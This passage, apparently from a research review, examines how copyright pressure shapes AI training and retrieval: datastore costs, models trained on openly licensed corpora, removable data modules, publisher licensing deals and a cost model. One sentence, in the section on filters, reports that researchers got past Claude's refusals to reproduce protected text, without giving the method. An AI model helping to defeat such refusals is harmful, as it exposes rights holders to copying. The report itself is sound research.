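The nearest-neighbour method gave SILO its best results, but it also needs the most storage. It stores a vector for every token, and each vector can contain a thousand or more numbers. Borgeaud and colleagues calculated that storing these vectors for the four billion tokens of Wikipedia would take 15 terabytes. RETRO, which stores one entry for each 64-token chunk, needed 215 gigabytes for the same text and 93 terabytes for its full datastore.

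Min and colleagues used compression to cut the disk space for one of their datastores by more than 98%, and perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.8. Speed was a bigger problem, because the software has to search the datastore again for every token. On Wikipedia text, SILO processed 1,829 tokens per second on its own, 420 with a retrieved block and 14 with its full nearest-neighbour datastore. A less thorough search raised that last figure to 71 with little loss of accuracy. The researchers' machine had slow disks, so better hardware would narrow the difference, but it is hard to persuade developers to adopt a method that slows a model this much.

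Searching for passages is far more practical. MassiveDS needed more than 12 terabytes of working memory to avoid delays of several minutes. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) cut this to 456 gigabytes, which fits on one large server, and searches took less than a second. They discarded about four-fifths of the web text as low quality, leaving a 380-billion-word datastore called CompactDS. A fast search through compressed vectors picks out a few hundred candidate passages, and a slower, more exact comparison ranks them.

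Retrieved passages also make the model's input longer, so each answer takes more computation. A developer can offset some of this by using a smaller model. Some designs, including SILO and Feldman's system, take their search vectors from the language model itself. When the developer updates that model, the old vectors may no longer match, and the software may have to reprocess the whole datastore.

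### Can a datastore supply reasoning as well as facts?

The main objection to keeping restricted text out of training is that a model may learn skills from it as well as facts. People learn how to follow an argument by reading books and articles, and a model may learn something similar by training on them. If so, a system trained without the restricted text could retrieve the right passage and still fail to use it.

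Geng, Zhao and Rush tested this in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024). They added nearest-neighbour datastores to three models with seven or eight billion weights. One datastore contained Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and the other contained nearly 4,000 mathematics textbooks. Each datastore improved perplexity on text similar to its contents. Both also generally helped with simple tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive.

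On reasoning tasks, the datastores usually made the models slightly worse. Llama 2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 13.5% with the textbook datastore and to 12.1% with the Wikipedia one. Most of the other losses were smaller, and a few scores rose. Even on questions written from Wikipedia articles, a datastore that contained Wikipedia text barely improved scores.

Poor search was only part of the problem. When the researchers ensured that the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours, Llama 3's accuracy roughly doubled on two sets of factual questions, but it still got about half of them wrong. One question was which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi, an earl of Northumbria, went to live. Answering it requires finding the town and then its rivers. The nearest-neighbour method compares each stored context with the current text separately and has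 no step that combines two passages.

This weakens one of SILO's results. Min and colleagues reported that a datastore raised SILO's average score on ten classification tasks from 57.0 to 71.1, just above Pythia's 70.8. Seven of the ten are among the simple tasks on which Geng and colleagues tested their datastores. The result shows that SILO could match Pythia at sorting reviews and news stories, but not that it could reason as well.

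The objection is weaker against systems that place passages in the model's input, because the model can then read several of them together. Lyu and colleagues gave the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 passages from CompactDS. Its score rose from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a set of difficult questions from 14 academic and professional fields, and from 46.9% to 55.9% on competition mathematics problems. Larger models also improved. The researchers had filtered out passages that closely resembled the test questions. Retrieval can therefore help with reasoning, perhaps by supplying a relevant method or a similar worked problem.

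Much of that help came from material that a developer might have to license. Text from educational PDFs raised the MMLU Pro score to 47.4%, more than any other single source, while Wikipedia raised it to 43.0% at most.

But Llama 3.1 was already a capable model with broad training. Shao and colleagues found that weaker models can benefit much less from retrieval. On simple factual questions, Pythia models gained as much from MassiveDS as OLMo models, which had more and better training data. But on medical exam questions and MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU Pro, the Pythia models stayed close to random guessing even with retrieval and 12 billion weights, while the OLMo models improved. Applying a textbook explanation to a new problem seems to take much more skill than copying a name out of a passage, and the datastore does not supply that skill.

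Min and colleagues found a similar limit when they swapped parts between SILO and Pythia. Using Pythia to predict the next word helped a lot, but using it to compute the search vectors made little difference, so most of SILO's remaining disadvantage came from its training, not its searches.

The limited-memory models kept their scores on language tests after training stopped rewarding them for storing facts, which suggests that facts, at least, can be separated from language skill. But the models still learned from all the prose around those facts. The results are weaker evidence that whole books can be left out without harming language skill, since that would remove the explanations and arguments too.

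But skill does not have to come from the restricted text itself. When Min and colleagues removed computer code from SILO's training data, the model's perplexity on philosophy papers rose from 24.2 to 36.4, probably because it had much less text to learn from. Pythia had trained on copyrighted books but still could not use retrieved passages on the harder exams. The amount and quality of training text may matter more than its legal status. None of these experiments settles the point, because none gave a web-scale datastore to a capable model trained only on open text.

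## How good are models trained only on open or licensed text?

Models trained on low-risk text have matched ordinary models with similar training budgets, but the ordinary models in those comparisons were about two years old. Current models are far better, probably more because they are trained more than because of the legal status of their text. In the most careful test so far, leaving out websites that object to AI crawlers hardly reduced models' general knowledge and slightly reduced their medical knowledge. That test did not cover modern books, which are harder to replace.

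### Three open-licence corpora

For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, about nine times as much as SILO's corpus. They used only public-domain and openly licensed text, including Wikipedia, patents, court opinions, open-access papers, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They did not accept licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation, and their rules excluded most modern books.

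They used the corpus to train Comma, a model with 7 billion weights. After training on one trillion tokens, Comma beat models of the same size and training budget, including the first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was strong on academic knowledge and programming but weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because the corpus has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a smaller model trained on the same corpus, which led other open models of its size but trailed Comma and models trained on riskier text.

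A second version of Comma, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2. To reach that total, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and repetition brings diminishing returns. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. A developer limited to the Common Pile would have far less fresh text than that.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) has about two trillion tokens and covers many more languages. It combines government records, old books and newspapers, scientific papers, code, Wikipedia and other openly licensed text. Langlais and colleagues trained models with 350 million and 1.2 billion weights on it and judged them comparable to others of their size. The larger model was comparable to Google's Gemma 3 1B on grammar, scoring 79.7% to Gemma's 79.9%. But it scored only 52.6% on choosing a sensible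 story ending and 54.1% on choosing a likely cause or effect, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma scored about 59% on each. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus alone is enough only for small models.

KL3M has the strictest rules. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, gathered 132 million documents from 16 sources, mostly American government bodies. A document qualifies if it was never under copyright, has entered the public domain, or has a licence with no conditions that a model developer would struggle to meet. Wikipedia does not qualify because its licence requires attribution and the use of the same licence for adaptations. The Wikimedia Foundation told the researchers that a general notice to customers would not satisfy those terms.

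Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of the three corpora. The Common Pile model beat the Common Corpus and KL3M models on every benchmark. A model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most benchmarks, but the Common Pile model scored highest on two tests of academic knowledge. Every corpus had enough text for this amount of training, so the results reflect the corpora's contents more than their size.

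### Apertus and publisher opt-outs

Apertus, a family of models from a project led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, uses a looser rule. Its developers train on ordinary web pages, most of them under copyright, unless the site's robots.txt file blocks AI crawlers. If a site blocks them now, the developers also remove its pages from older crawls dating back to 2013, according to *Apertus* (2025). This policy roughly follows the European text and data mining exception, though it could miss an opt-out that appears only in a site's terms of use.

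The rule allows the use of any site not known to object, which leaves much more text to train on. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that excluding sites known to object removed about 2% of one collection of illustrated web pages. Keeping only sites that appeared in their robots.txt database would have removed about 96%.

The developers also try to limit memorisation by leaving a random subset of tokens out of the loss L during training, so the model never learns to predict every word of a passage. This could help in a country whose courts treat memorised text as a copy.

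Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, is one of the strongest recent models trained under such limits. It comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the smaller one averaged 43.5% on factual tests and 53.1% on reasoning, mathematics and code. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 42.1% and 45.5%, but the newer Qwen3.5 9B scored 60.1% and 71.9%.

The larger version scores well below current models that have fewer than half as many weights. The table gives scores in per cent for the finished models, with extended reasoning modes turned off.

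| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and professional knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 52.9 | 65.3 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.9 |

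The leading closed models are stronger still, so Apertus is further from the frontier than these figures suggest. Extended reasoning raised the larger Apertus model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition to 21.7%, well short of the 78.8% that OLMo's reasoning version scored.

Opt-outs probably explain little of this. Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages, and in the latest round of training its developers used only half the planned tokens for the 70-billion-weight model, to free computing time for their next project. A fair test of the effect of opt-outs has to hold everything else constant.

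### What is lost when objecting sites are left out

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) ran that test with models of 1.5 billion weights. One model trained on a large collection of educational web pages, and another trained on the same collection without the sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. Excluding those sites removed 8% of the tokens. Over ten general benchmarks, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the filtered collection averaged 42.8%, so there was no measurable loss.

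The researchers then removed 1,158 news sites as well, and the average was 42.6%. Scores on questions about political claims and changing facts did not fall either. One reason is that other sites republish the news. When the researchers applied the opt-outs, the share of documents containing a long passage also found on the *New York Times* site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Blocking crawlers therefore does not keep all of a publisher's text out of training.

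Medicine was the clearest exception. When the researchers added medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central back near the end of a long training run, scores rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on biomedical research questions and from 44.5% to 46.9% on health and science claims. Adding back news or mathematics and science sites had no consistent effect. But the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from news and 1.4 billion from mathematics and science, so the difference may partly reflect the amount of data. The filtered model was also worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting deliberately misleading claims.

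These results support leaving news out of training and retrieving it instead, since the model loses little and a datastore can hold current stories. They are weaker evidence for large models, which can store many more obscure facts and so could lose more. They also provide little evidence about modern books, because both models trained only on web pages.

### FlexOlmo

A developer can also train on restricted text in a way that lets its owner withdraw it later. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a model from separately trained modules:

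1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates part of every layer and trains only the duplicate, on the owner's own text. The original stays frozen beside it, which teaches the new module to work with the public model.
3. The owner also trains a vector that represents the kind of text the module suits. It starts as the average of vectors for a sample of the owner's documents.
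4. The owner sends the module and its vector to the developer and keeps the text.
5. The developer combines all the modules in one network. At each layer, a component called a router compares the current token's internal representation with every module's vector and picks the modules that match best.
6. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's module and vector. The rest of the model needs no retraining.

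The network mixes the outputs of the chosen modules:

y = Σ wᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's internal representation, Mᵢ(x) is the output of module i, and wᵢ is larger when the module's vector matches x more closely. Deleting a module removes its term from the sum. No other module learned from that owner's text, so deletion gives a much firmer guarantee that the text's influence is gone than unlearning usually can. An optional last step, which tunes all the vectors together on public text resembling the owners' data, weakens the guarantee slightly.

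Shi and colleagues combined a public model of 7 billion weights with seven modules, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The researchers stood in for the data owners, using text that was mostly already available to researchers. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Most of the improvement came from mathematics and code. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on other tasks.

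Keeping the data separate can lower performance. In a smaller trial with four modules, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a similar network trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice the computation. When that network was limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3.

FlexOlmo lets data owners opt out without relying on retrieval, because the knowledge from their data is stored in the weights of a module that can be removed. But this opt-out is much coarser than deleting a document from a datastore. A newspaper that wants to withdraw one article has to retrain its module, and nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded.

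A module may also contain memorised text. The researchers gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with its mathematics module, and 0.1% from a model that had never trained on them. A publisher can accept that risk when it trains or licenses its own module, but a developer that trains a news module without permission faces the same copyright claims as any other developer.

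### Mislabelled licences

An open-licence corpus can contain text with false licence labels, because people often post work they do not own under licences they have no right to grant. Researchers call this licence laundering. A false licence gives the developer no permission to use the text, so training on it still depends on fair use or another exception.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a typical case in which a dataset's page listed a licence that allows commercial use, although its creators had derived the data from a collection restricted to non-commercial use. A licence for a whole collection can also mislead, because it may cover the compiler's work but not the documents inside.

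For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues accepted only sources where they were confident that the copyright owner had supplied the licence. They rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, because its licence information is often wrong, and they picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. Common Corpus relies on OpenAlex for most of its scientific papers. Bommarito and colleagues say they found a significant amount of restricted text in Common Corpus after only a quick look, though they did not measure how much. Strict checks can also miss restricted text, such as a passage from a novel still under copyright quoted in a public-domain government report. Kandpal and colleagues warn that such passages may remain in the Common Pile.

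### Synthetic text

Developers can supplement scarce open text with text written by another model. *MixtureVitae* (2025) combines permissively licensed text with synthetic examples because models trained on the human-written text alone lagged in reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Apertus 1.5 on reasoning written by stronger models, so some of its skill comes from models whose training data its developers did not control.

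Synthetic text does not necessarily infringe the copyright in the text used to train the model that generated it, since facts and general methods are free to reuse. But a model that has memorised a passage may repeat it in synthetic text, and a model trained on that text may then memorise it too. A developer could also have a model paraphrase protected articles to disguise their source, a practice that *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) tries to detect. Kandpal and colleagues left out model-written text because it is unclear whether its creators can license it freely.

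Contracts are a separate obstacle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most commercial AI services forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. Even minor tools can have such restrictions. Agaram's developers used two programs that convert scanned pages to text, then found that the terms of both addressed training on their output. They asked both companies for permission, but neither had granted it by late October 2026.

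### Coverage and cost of paid text

Open licences cover some fields much better than others. Programmers and scientists often choose them, while novelists and newspapers rarely do. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found that even in one biomedical training set, only 1,431 of the 2,657 articles had permissive licences.

A licensed corpus could fill some of these gaps, but paying for everything would be expensive. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people to write a typical training set, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Permission to copy existing text might cost less. A developer also does not need to buy everything, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that medical text is a better purchase for training than news.

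Paying for licenses would not be enough to produce a complete corpus, because a developer can negotiate with a large publisher but not with the owners of millions of blogs and hobby sites. Those sites may contain much of the commonsense knowledge that Comma lacked.

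## How have developers responded to the legal pressure so far?

The largest AI developers continue to defend in court their use of copyrighted text for training, and they are paying more and more publishers for articles that their chatbots can use in answers. Some of these licences also cover training. There is little sign that developers are moving knowledge out of their models. Recent models answer far more factual questions correctly without searching than models from 2025 did.

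### Licences for training and licences for answers

A developer can buy copies of a work without licensing it, as Anthropic did with the print books it scanned. News publishers usually sell licences instead. A training licence lets a developer use articles to adjust a model's weights, typically for a lump sum or a fixed yearly fee. A retrieval licence, which the industry often calls a "grounding" licence, lets a system fetch articles and use them in answers. Digiday's *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing* explains that retrieval fees more often depend on use. The developer may pay for each query or each page its crawler fetches, or share its advertising revenue.

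The table gives examples from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), which collects figures mostly from press reports. Few of the companies have confirmed the figures.

| Publisher and AI company | Date | What the licence covers | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Training and answers | Up to $50 million a year |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon | May 2025 | Training and answers | $20–25 million a year |
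| *The Washington Post* and OpenAI | April 2025 | Summaries, quotations and links in answers | Undisclosed |
| USA Today Co. and Perplexity | July 2025 | Answers | A share of advertising revenue |
| People Inc. and Microsoft | Late 2025 | Answers | Payment per use |
| 17 publishers and Snowflake | June 2026 | Answers from business AI agents | Six figures |

Outsiders often can't tell which kind of licence a publisher has sold. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, writes that seven publishers agreed in December 2025 to let Meta incorporate their content into its Llama model. Everything-PR lists the same agreements as providing real-time news for Meta's chatbot, with links to the publishers' sites.

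Rob Kelly, who writes the newsletter Media and the Machine, had logged 99 public AI licensing deals by September 2026. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports his finding that the vast majority of deals in 2024 included training, while about 40 to 50% now emphasise it. That comparison exaggerates the change, since a deal can include training without emphasising it. Kelly's count of deals that provide attribution or live access is more useful. It rises from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024, 18 in 2025 and a projected 34 in 2026, according to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). Kelly projected only 36 deals of any kind for 2026, so many must cover both training and live access. Developers seem to be adding retrieval rights to training rights more often than replacing training rights with retrieval rights.

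A licence does not show that a developer thinks it needs permission. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, but Sag (2025) points out in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that Reddit does not own the copyright in them. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that Anthropic signed its first deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press, in November 2026. The deal reportedly covers live election results, which are facts that copyright does not protect, so Anthropic was probably paying more for speed and accuracy than for legal protection.

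### Pay-per-crawl and machine-readable terms

Most websites are too small to negotiate a contract with an AI developer, but they can set a price for automated visitors. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for millions of sites, started blocking AI crawlers by default in mid-2025 and launched a marketplace called pay-per-crawl. It works in four steps:

1. An AI company's crawler requests a page.
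2. Cloudflare checks whether the publisher has chosen to admit that crawler free, block it or charge it.
3. If there is a charge, Cloudflare withholds the page and returns the web's standard "payment required" code with a price.
4. If the crawler's operator accepts the price, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the operator and pays the publisher.

A publisher can also state its terms without enforcing them. TechBriefly's *Microsoft's new platform allows AI firms to shop for licensed data* (2026) describes Really Simple Licensing (RSL) as a publisher-backed open standard. RSL lets a site's robots.txt file point to a machine-readable licence, which can set different terms, including a price, for training on the site's content and for using it in answers.

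This difference matters in court because Judge Stein held that ignoring robots.txt does not circumvent a barrier, and an RSL licence on its own is no harder to ignore. Cloudflare's block does stop a crawler. If a court treats the block as an effective technical measure, a developer that evades it could infringe under Szpunar's test even if its chatbot repeats only facts.

Blocking works less well if a developer can get the same text from someone else. *The New York Times* and other newspapers sued Brave, a browser and search company, in November 2026, alleging that it scrapes their articles and sells them to AI companies.

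Pay-per-crawl charges for fetching a page, whatever the system then does with it. Digiday reports that AI systems sometimes fetch the same article thousands of times a day. If they learned to fetch it once and keep a copy, the publisher's income would collapse. Other schemes therefore pay according to use. Yahoo has joined a collective licence under which a publisher may earn less when an AI product only checks a fact against the publisher's article (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace lets publishers set their own terms and reports how AI companies use their content (Search Engine Roundtable, *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace*).

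### Filters, indemnities and blaming the user

Developers also try to stop chatbots from reproducing protected text. They train models to refuse requests for whole chapters, and some run software that compares draft answers with known works. These measures are cheaper than retraining, but Ahmed and colleagues got past Claude's refusals. Licences may also require filters, and Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) advises rights holders to demand guardrails against infringing output.

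Business customers worry that a rights holder will sue them over something a chatbot wrote. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend paying customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims and cover any damages, provided they leave the built-in filters on. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar promises. These indemnities move the risk from the customer to the developer without reducing it, though they give the developer a stronger reason to improve its filters. Outsell's *Models & Junk Food* reports that developers, in turn, now look for licensed datasets whose sellers offer an indemnity.

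Some lawyers would blame users more. IAPP (2025), a privacy professionals' association, reported a debate in which the lawyer Van Lindberg compared chatbots to video recorders. The U.S. Supreme Court had refused to hold a maker of those recorders liable for its customers' copying. Simone Procas, a lawyer for *The New York Times*, replied that users could not obtain the newspaper's articles if developers had not trained on them. The Munich court rejected a version of Lindberg's argument when it held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics that users had requested.

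### Lenient countries, lobbying and settlements

A developer can train in a country with looser rules, such as Japan. It's hard to show that anyone has chosen a location for this reason, because electricity, chips and staff also affect the choice. Location helped Stability AI avoid Getty's training claim, but it does not protect a developer that sells the model in a country where courts treat memorised works in the weights as copies.

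Developers have also campaigned to change the law or keep it favourable. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to protect training as fair use. In October 2026 it published excerpts from 20 court briefs that support its position, and Rijo notes that it left out the Wikimedia Foundation's doubts about retrieval. Lobbying abroad has had mixed results. In 2025 South Korea's president promised to ease copyright rules for AI, and the British government was working on a copyright exception that would let companies train without permission. A House of Lords committee has since recommended ruling out any such exception, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026).

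Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, while the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* ended its lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 by signing a commercial agreement, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*. The agreement gives ChatGPT real-time access to *Folha*'s journalism, so OpenAI resolved a copyright dispute partly by buying retrieval rights.

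### A comparison of expected costs

A developer deciding whether to train on contested text can compare the expected cost of each design:

Training: N × q × s

Retrieval: F + A + P

N is the number of works, q is the chance of losing in court, and s is the sum owed per work. F is licence fees, A is expected liability for answers, and P is the revenue lost because the system performs worse.

Suppose a developer that earns $20 billion a year is deciding how to use news articles over the next five years. It could train on the articles in the case against OpenAI, or keep them out of training and retrieve articles under licence.

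| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Works, N | 10.8 million | Number the news publishers assert |
| Chance of losing, q | 20% | Illustration |
| Sum per work, s | $750 | US minimum for statutory damages |
| **Training** | **$1.62 billion** | |
| Licence fees, F | $500 million | About $100 million a year, from reported deals |
| Liability for answers, A | $5 million | 17,000 works, the number CNN says Perplexity copied, at $750 each, with an illustrative 40% chance of losing |
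| Lost revenue, P | $1 billion | Illustration: 1% of revenue |
| **Retrieval** | **$1.51 billion** | |

The licence fee is the sum of the five OpenAI deals with published amounts, which total about $80 million a year, and what Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times*. It excludes many other publishers, so a complete set of licences would cost more.

Retrieval comes out slightly cheaper, but small changes reverse the result.

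| Changed assumption | Training | Retrieval | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of losing over training | $0.81 billion | $1.51 billion | Training |
| Only a tenth as many awards, because many articles belong to compilations | $0.16 billion | $1.51 billion | Training |
| $3,100 per work, as in Anthropic's settlement | $6.70 billion | $1.52 billion | Retrieval |
| 2% of revenue lost | $1.62 billion | $2.51 billion | Training |
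| No revenue lost | $1.62 billion | $0.51 billion | Retrieval |

The first table also understates the cost of training. A chatbot that answers questions about the news needs current articles even if its developer trained on old ones, so the developer pays for retrieval either way. Licence fees and liability for answers then cancel out, and the developer is left to weigh $1.62 billion in expected damages from training against $1 billion in revenue lost by not training. On these figures, training is worth the risk only if the chance of losing is below about 12%.

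The estimate of lost revenue is the least reliable figure here. Fan and colleagues found almost no loss from leaving out news sites, which would favour retrieval, but they tested small models. A developer might expect a much larger loss if it had to give up modern books as well as news. The comparison applies only to future models, because moving articles into a datastore does not undo the copying done to train earlier ones.

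### Is web search a response to the law?

Web search became a standard feature of chatbots while the lawsuits were multiplying, but developers had good reasons to add it anyway, including the need for up-to-date information. Microsoft Advertising's *Building a new AI economy that creates value for everyone* (2026) promotes Microsoft's search service, which supplies web text to Copilot and ChatGPT, as a source of current knowledge.

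Search also makes answers more accurate. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 55.8% of one set of factual questions from its weights and 77.7% of a different set with web search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The gap does not measure exactly how much search helps because the questions differ, but the search questions often require several lookups, which makes the improvement more impressive.

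Legal pressure is also unlikely to make developers only add search, since retrieving material without a license can be harder to defend than training on it. A decline in what models know without searching would be a better sign of legal pressure.

### What models know without searching

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models without tools on 6,000 difficult questions across 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. In November 2025 the best models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, answered 39% correctly. Artificial Analysis later recorded 57% for GPT-5.5 on its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, and then 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) removed questions that had become too easy, and Fable 5.1 still scored 68%.

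Google's models improved too. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% on SimpleQA Verified, another test without search, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 72.1%, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

Such scores can mislead because some models decline to answer when they are unsure. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of the questions until testers told it to guess. But declining to answer cannot explain Anthropic's gains on AA-Omniscience. In 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and about 31% incorrectly. Even if it had guessed on the remaining third and got half right, it would have scored about 53%, well below Fable 5.1.

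Leaked answers don't seem to explain the rise either. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and 86 models scored almost the same on the private questions as on the public ones.

Parametric knowledge is therefore growing, at least in the most capable models. Cheaper models often have much less of it. On the original SimpleQA, GPT-5's main reasoning version scored 55% without web access and its "mini" version scored 22%, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. That gap probably reflects size and cost, since the same developer made both models under the same law.

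Developers also have a technical reason to keep facts in the weights. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs background knowledge to search well, for instance to recognise an acronym in the user's question. Still, these tests measure knowledge of facts, not of protected wording. A developer could leave out a newspaper's articles and teach its model the same facts from other sources, so rising scores do not show that the developer used the articles.

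### Can publishers bargain?

Schrepel disputes Szpunar's view that publishers can bargain from a strong position, and adds that no competition authority has found that they can. Five authorities have examined publishers' negotiations with Google since 2020, and Szpunar cited none of them.

Schrepel's point about lost search traffic matters less when publishers deal with developers that, unlike Google, send them few readers. To make AI companies negotiate, Dow Jones changed its robots.txt files in May 2026 to refuse all crawlers by default, then approved more than 60. News Corp, which owns Dow Jones, licenses text to OpenAI and Meta while suing Perplexity and Brave. Its chief executive, Robert Thomson, has said the company will sue AI companies that don't pay for its journalism.

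Few publishers can make that threat credible. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million, while OpenAI reportedly pays two large Indian newspaper groups about $5 million and $3 million a year. Brookings finds local and non-English publishers almost absent from the market. It also reports that publishers with AI deals once received noticeably more clicks from chatbots than those without, but this advantage had almost disappeared by late 2025.

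Smaller publishers may do better by licensing their work together. The News/Media Alliance, which represents about 2,200 American publishers, has an agreement with the AI company Bria that its members can join, and Bria shares half the revenue with them. *The New York Times* has joined SPUR, a coalition that seeks common standards for licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

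It is uncertain how long the payments will last. A British publishing report, summarised in Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026), says the licensing market is established for both training and retrieval, but The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) calls the deals experiments that depend on investors' money. People Inc. reported $52.7 million in quarterly "licensing and other" revenue in late 2026, and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. A publisher could lose much of this kind of income if one or two buyers did not renew.

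### Which developers can afford licences

Fixed licence fees favour large AI companies. The $100 million a year in the cost comparison is 0.5% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 50% for one that earns $200 million. OpenAI had 24 public licensing deals by June 2026, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta.

Paying per use makes retrieval more affordable for small developers, because their costs rise only as they gain users. Microsoft says it will charge a low technology fee and take no cut of transactions on its marketplace, according to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026). But small developers who use the marketplace would depend on a competitor for access to news. Brookings also warns that fees and rules will be hard to change once everyone has accepted them.

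Training licences do not offer the same access. Sag estimates that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3, so even a rich developer could not license enough news to replace the open web. He thinks a collective licence would not help much, because nobody can reliably tell which works influenced an answer and pay their owners accordingly. If courts required permission for training, small developers would have to rely mostly on open text and pay per use to retrieve the rest, while the largest could also buy the best private collections for training.

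## Does retrieval make a system's answers easier to control and to trace to sources?

Retrieval lets an operator firmly control which documents reach a model, but gives much less control over what the model does with them. An operator's records can prove that a system looked up a newspaper's article, but not that the model relied on it. Tracing an answer to particular training data is even harder.

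### What an operator controls

A hospital that runs an AI assistant for its staff can fill the datastore with its own treatment guidelines and leave out health forums. When a guideline changes, the hospital can replace one document without retraining the model. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) lists both the use of a company's own documents and quick updates among the benefits of RAG.

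The hospital can also set permissions for each user by attaching a list of authorised readers to every document. The software then searches only the documents that the person asking may open. If a nurse asks about a colleague's salary, the payroll file never enters the model's input. This is much safer than giving the model every file and telling it to keep some secret. Training the model on the payroll file would remove this protection, because all users get answers from the same weights unless the developer trains separate models or modules for different groups.

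These controls apply only to the datastore. The model may still answer from its weights, even if the datastore contains something different.

### When retrieved text contradicts the weights

When Lewis and colleagues swapped one year's Wikipedia index for another year's, their system's answers about world leaders mostly changed with it. Other experiments have had mixed results, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites several of them. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced names in retrieved passages with other names, and the model kept its learned answer 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that contradicted what they had learned, and the models followed the passages 96% of the time.

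The quality of the evidence probably explains the difference. Swapping one name in a passage may make it incoherent, while a passage written to support a different answer is coherent. The number of passages also matters. When Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages, models fell back on a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

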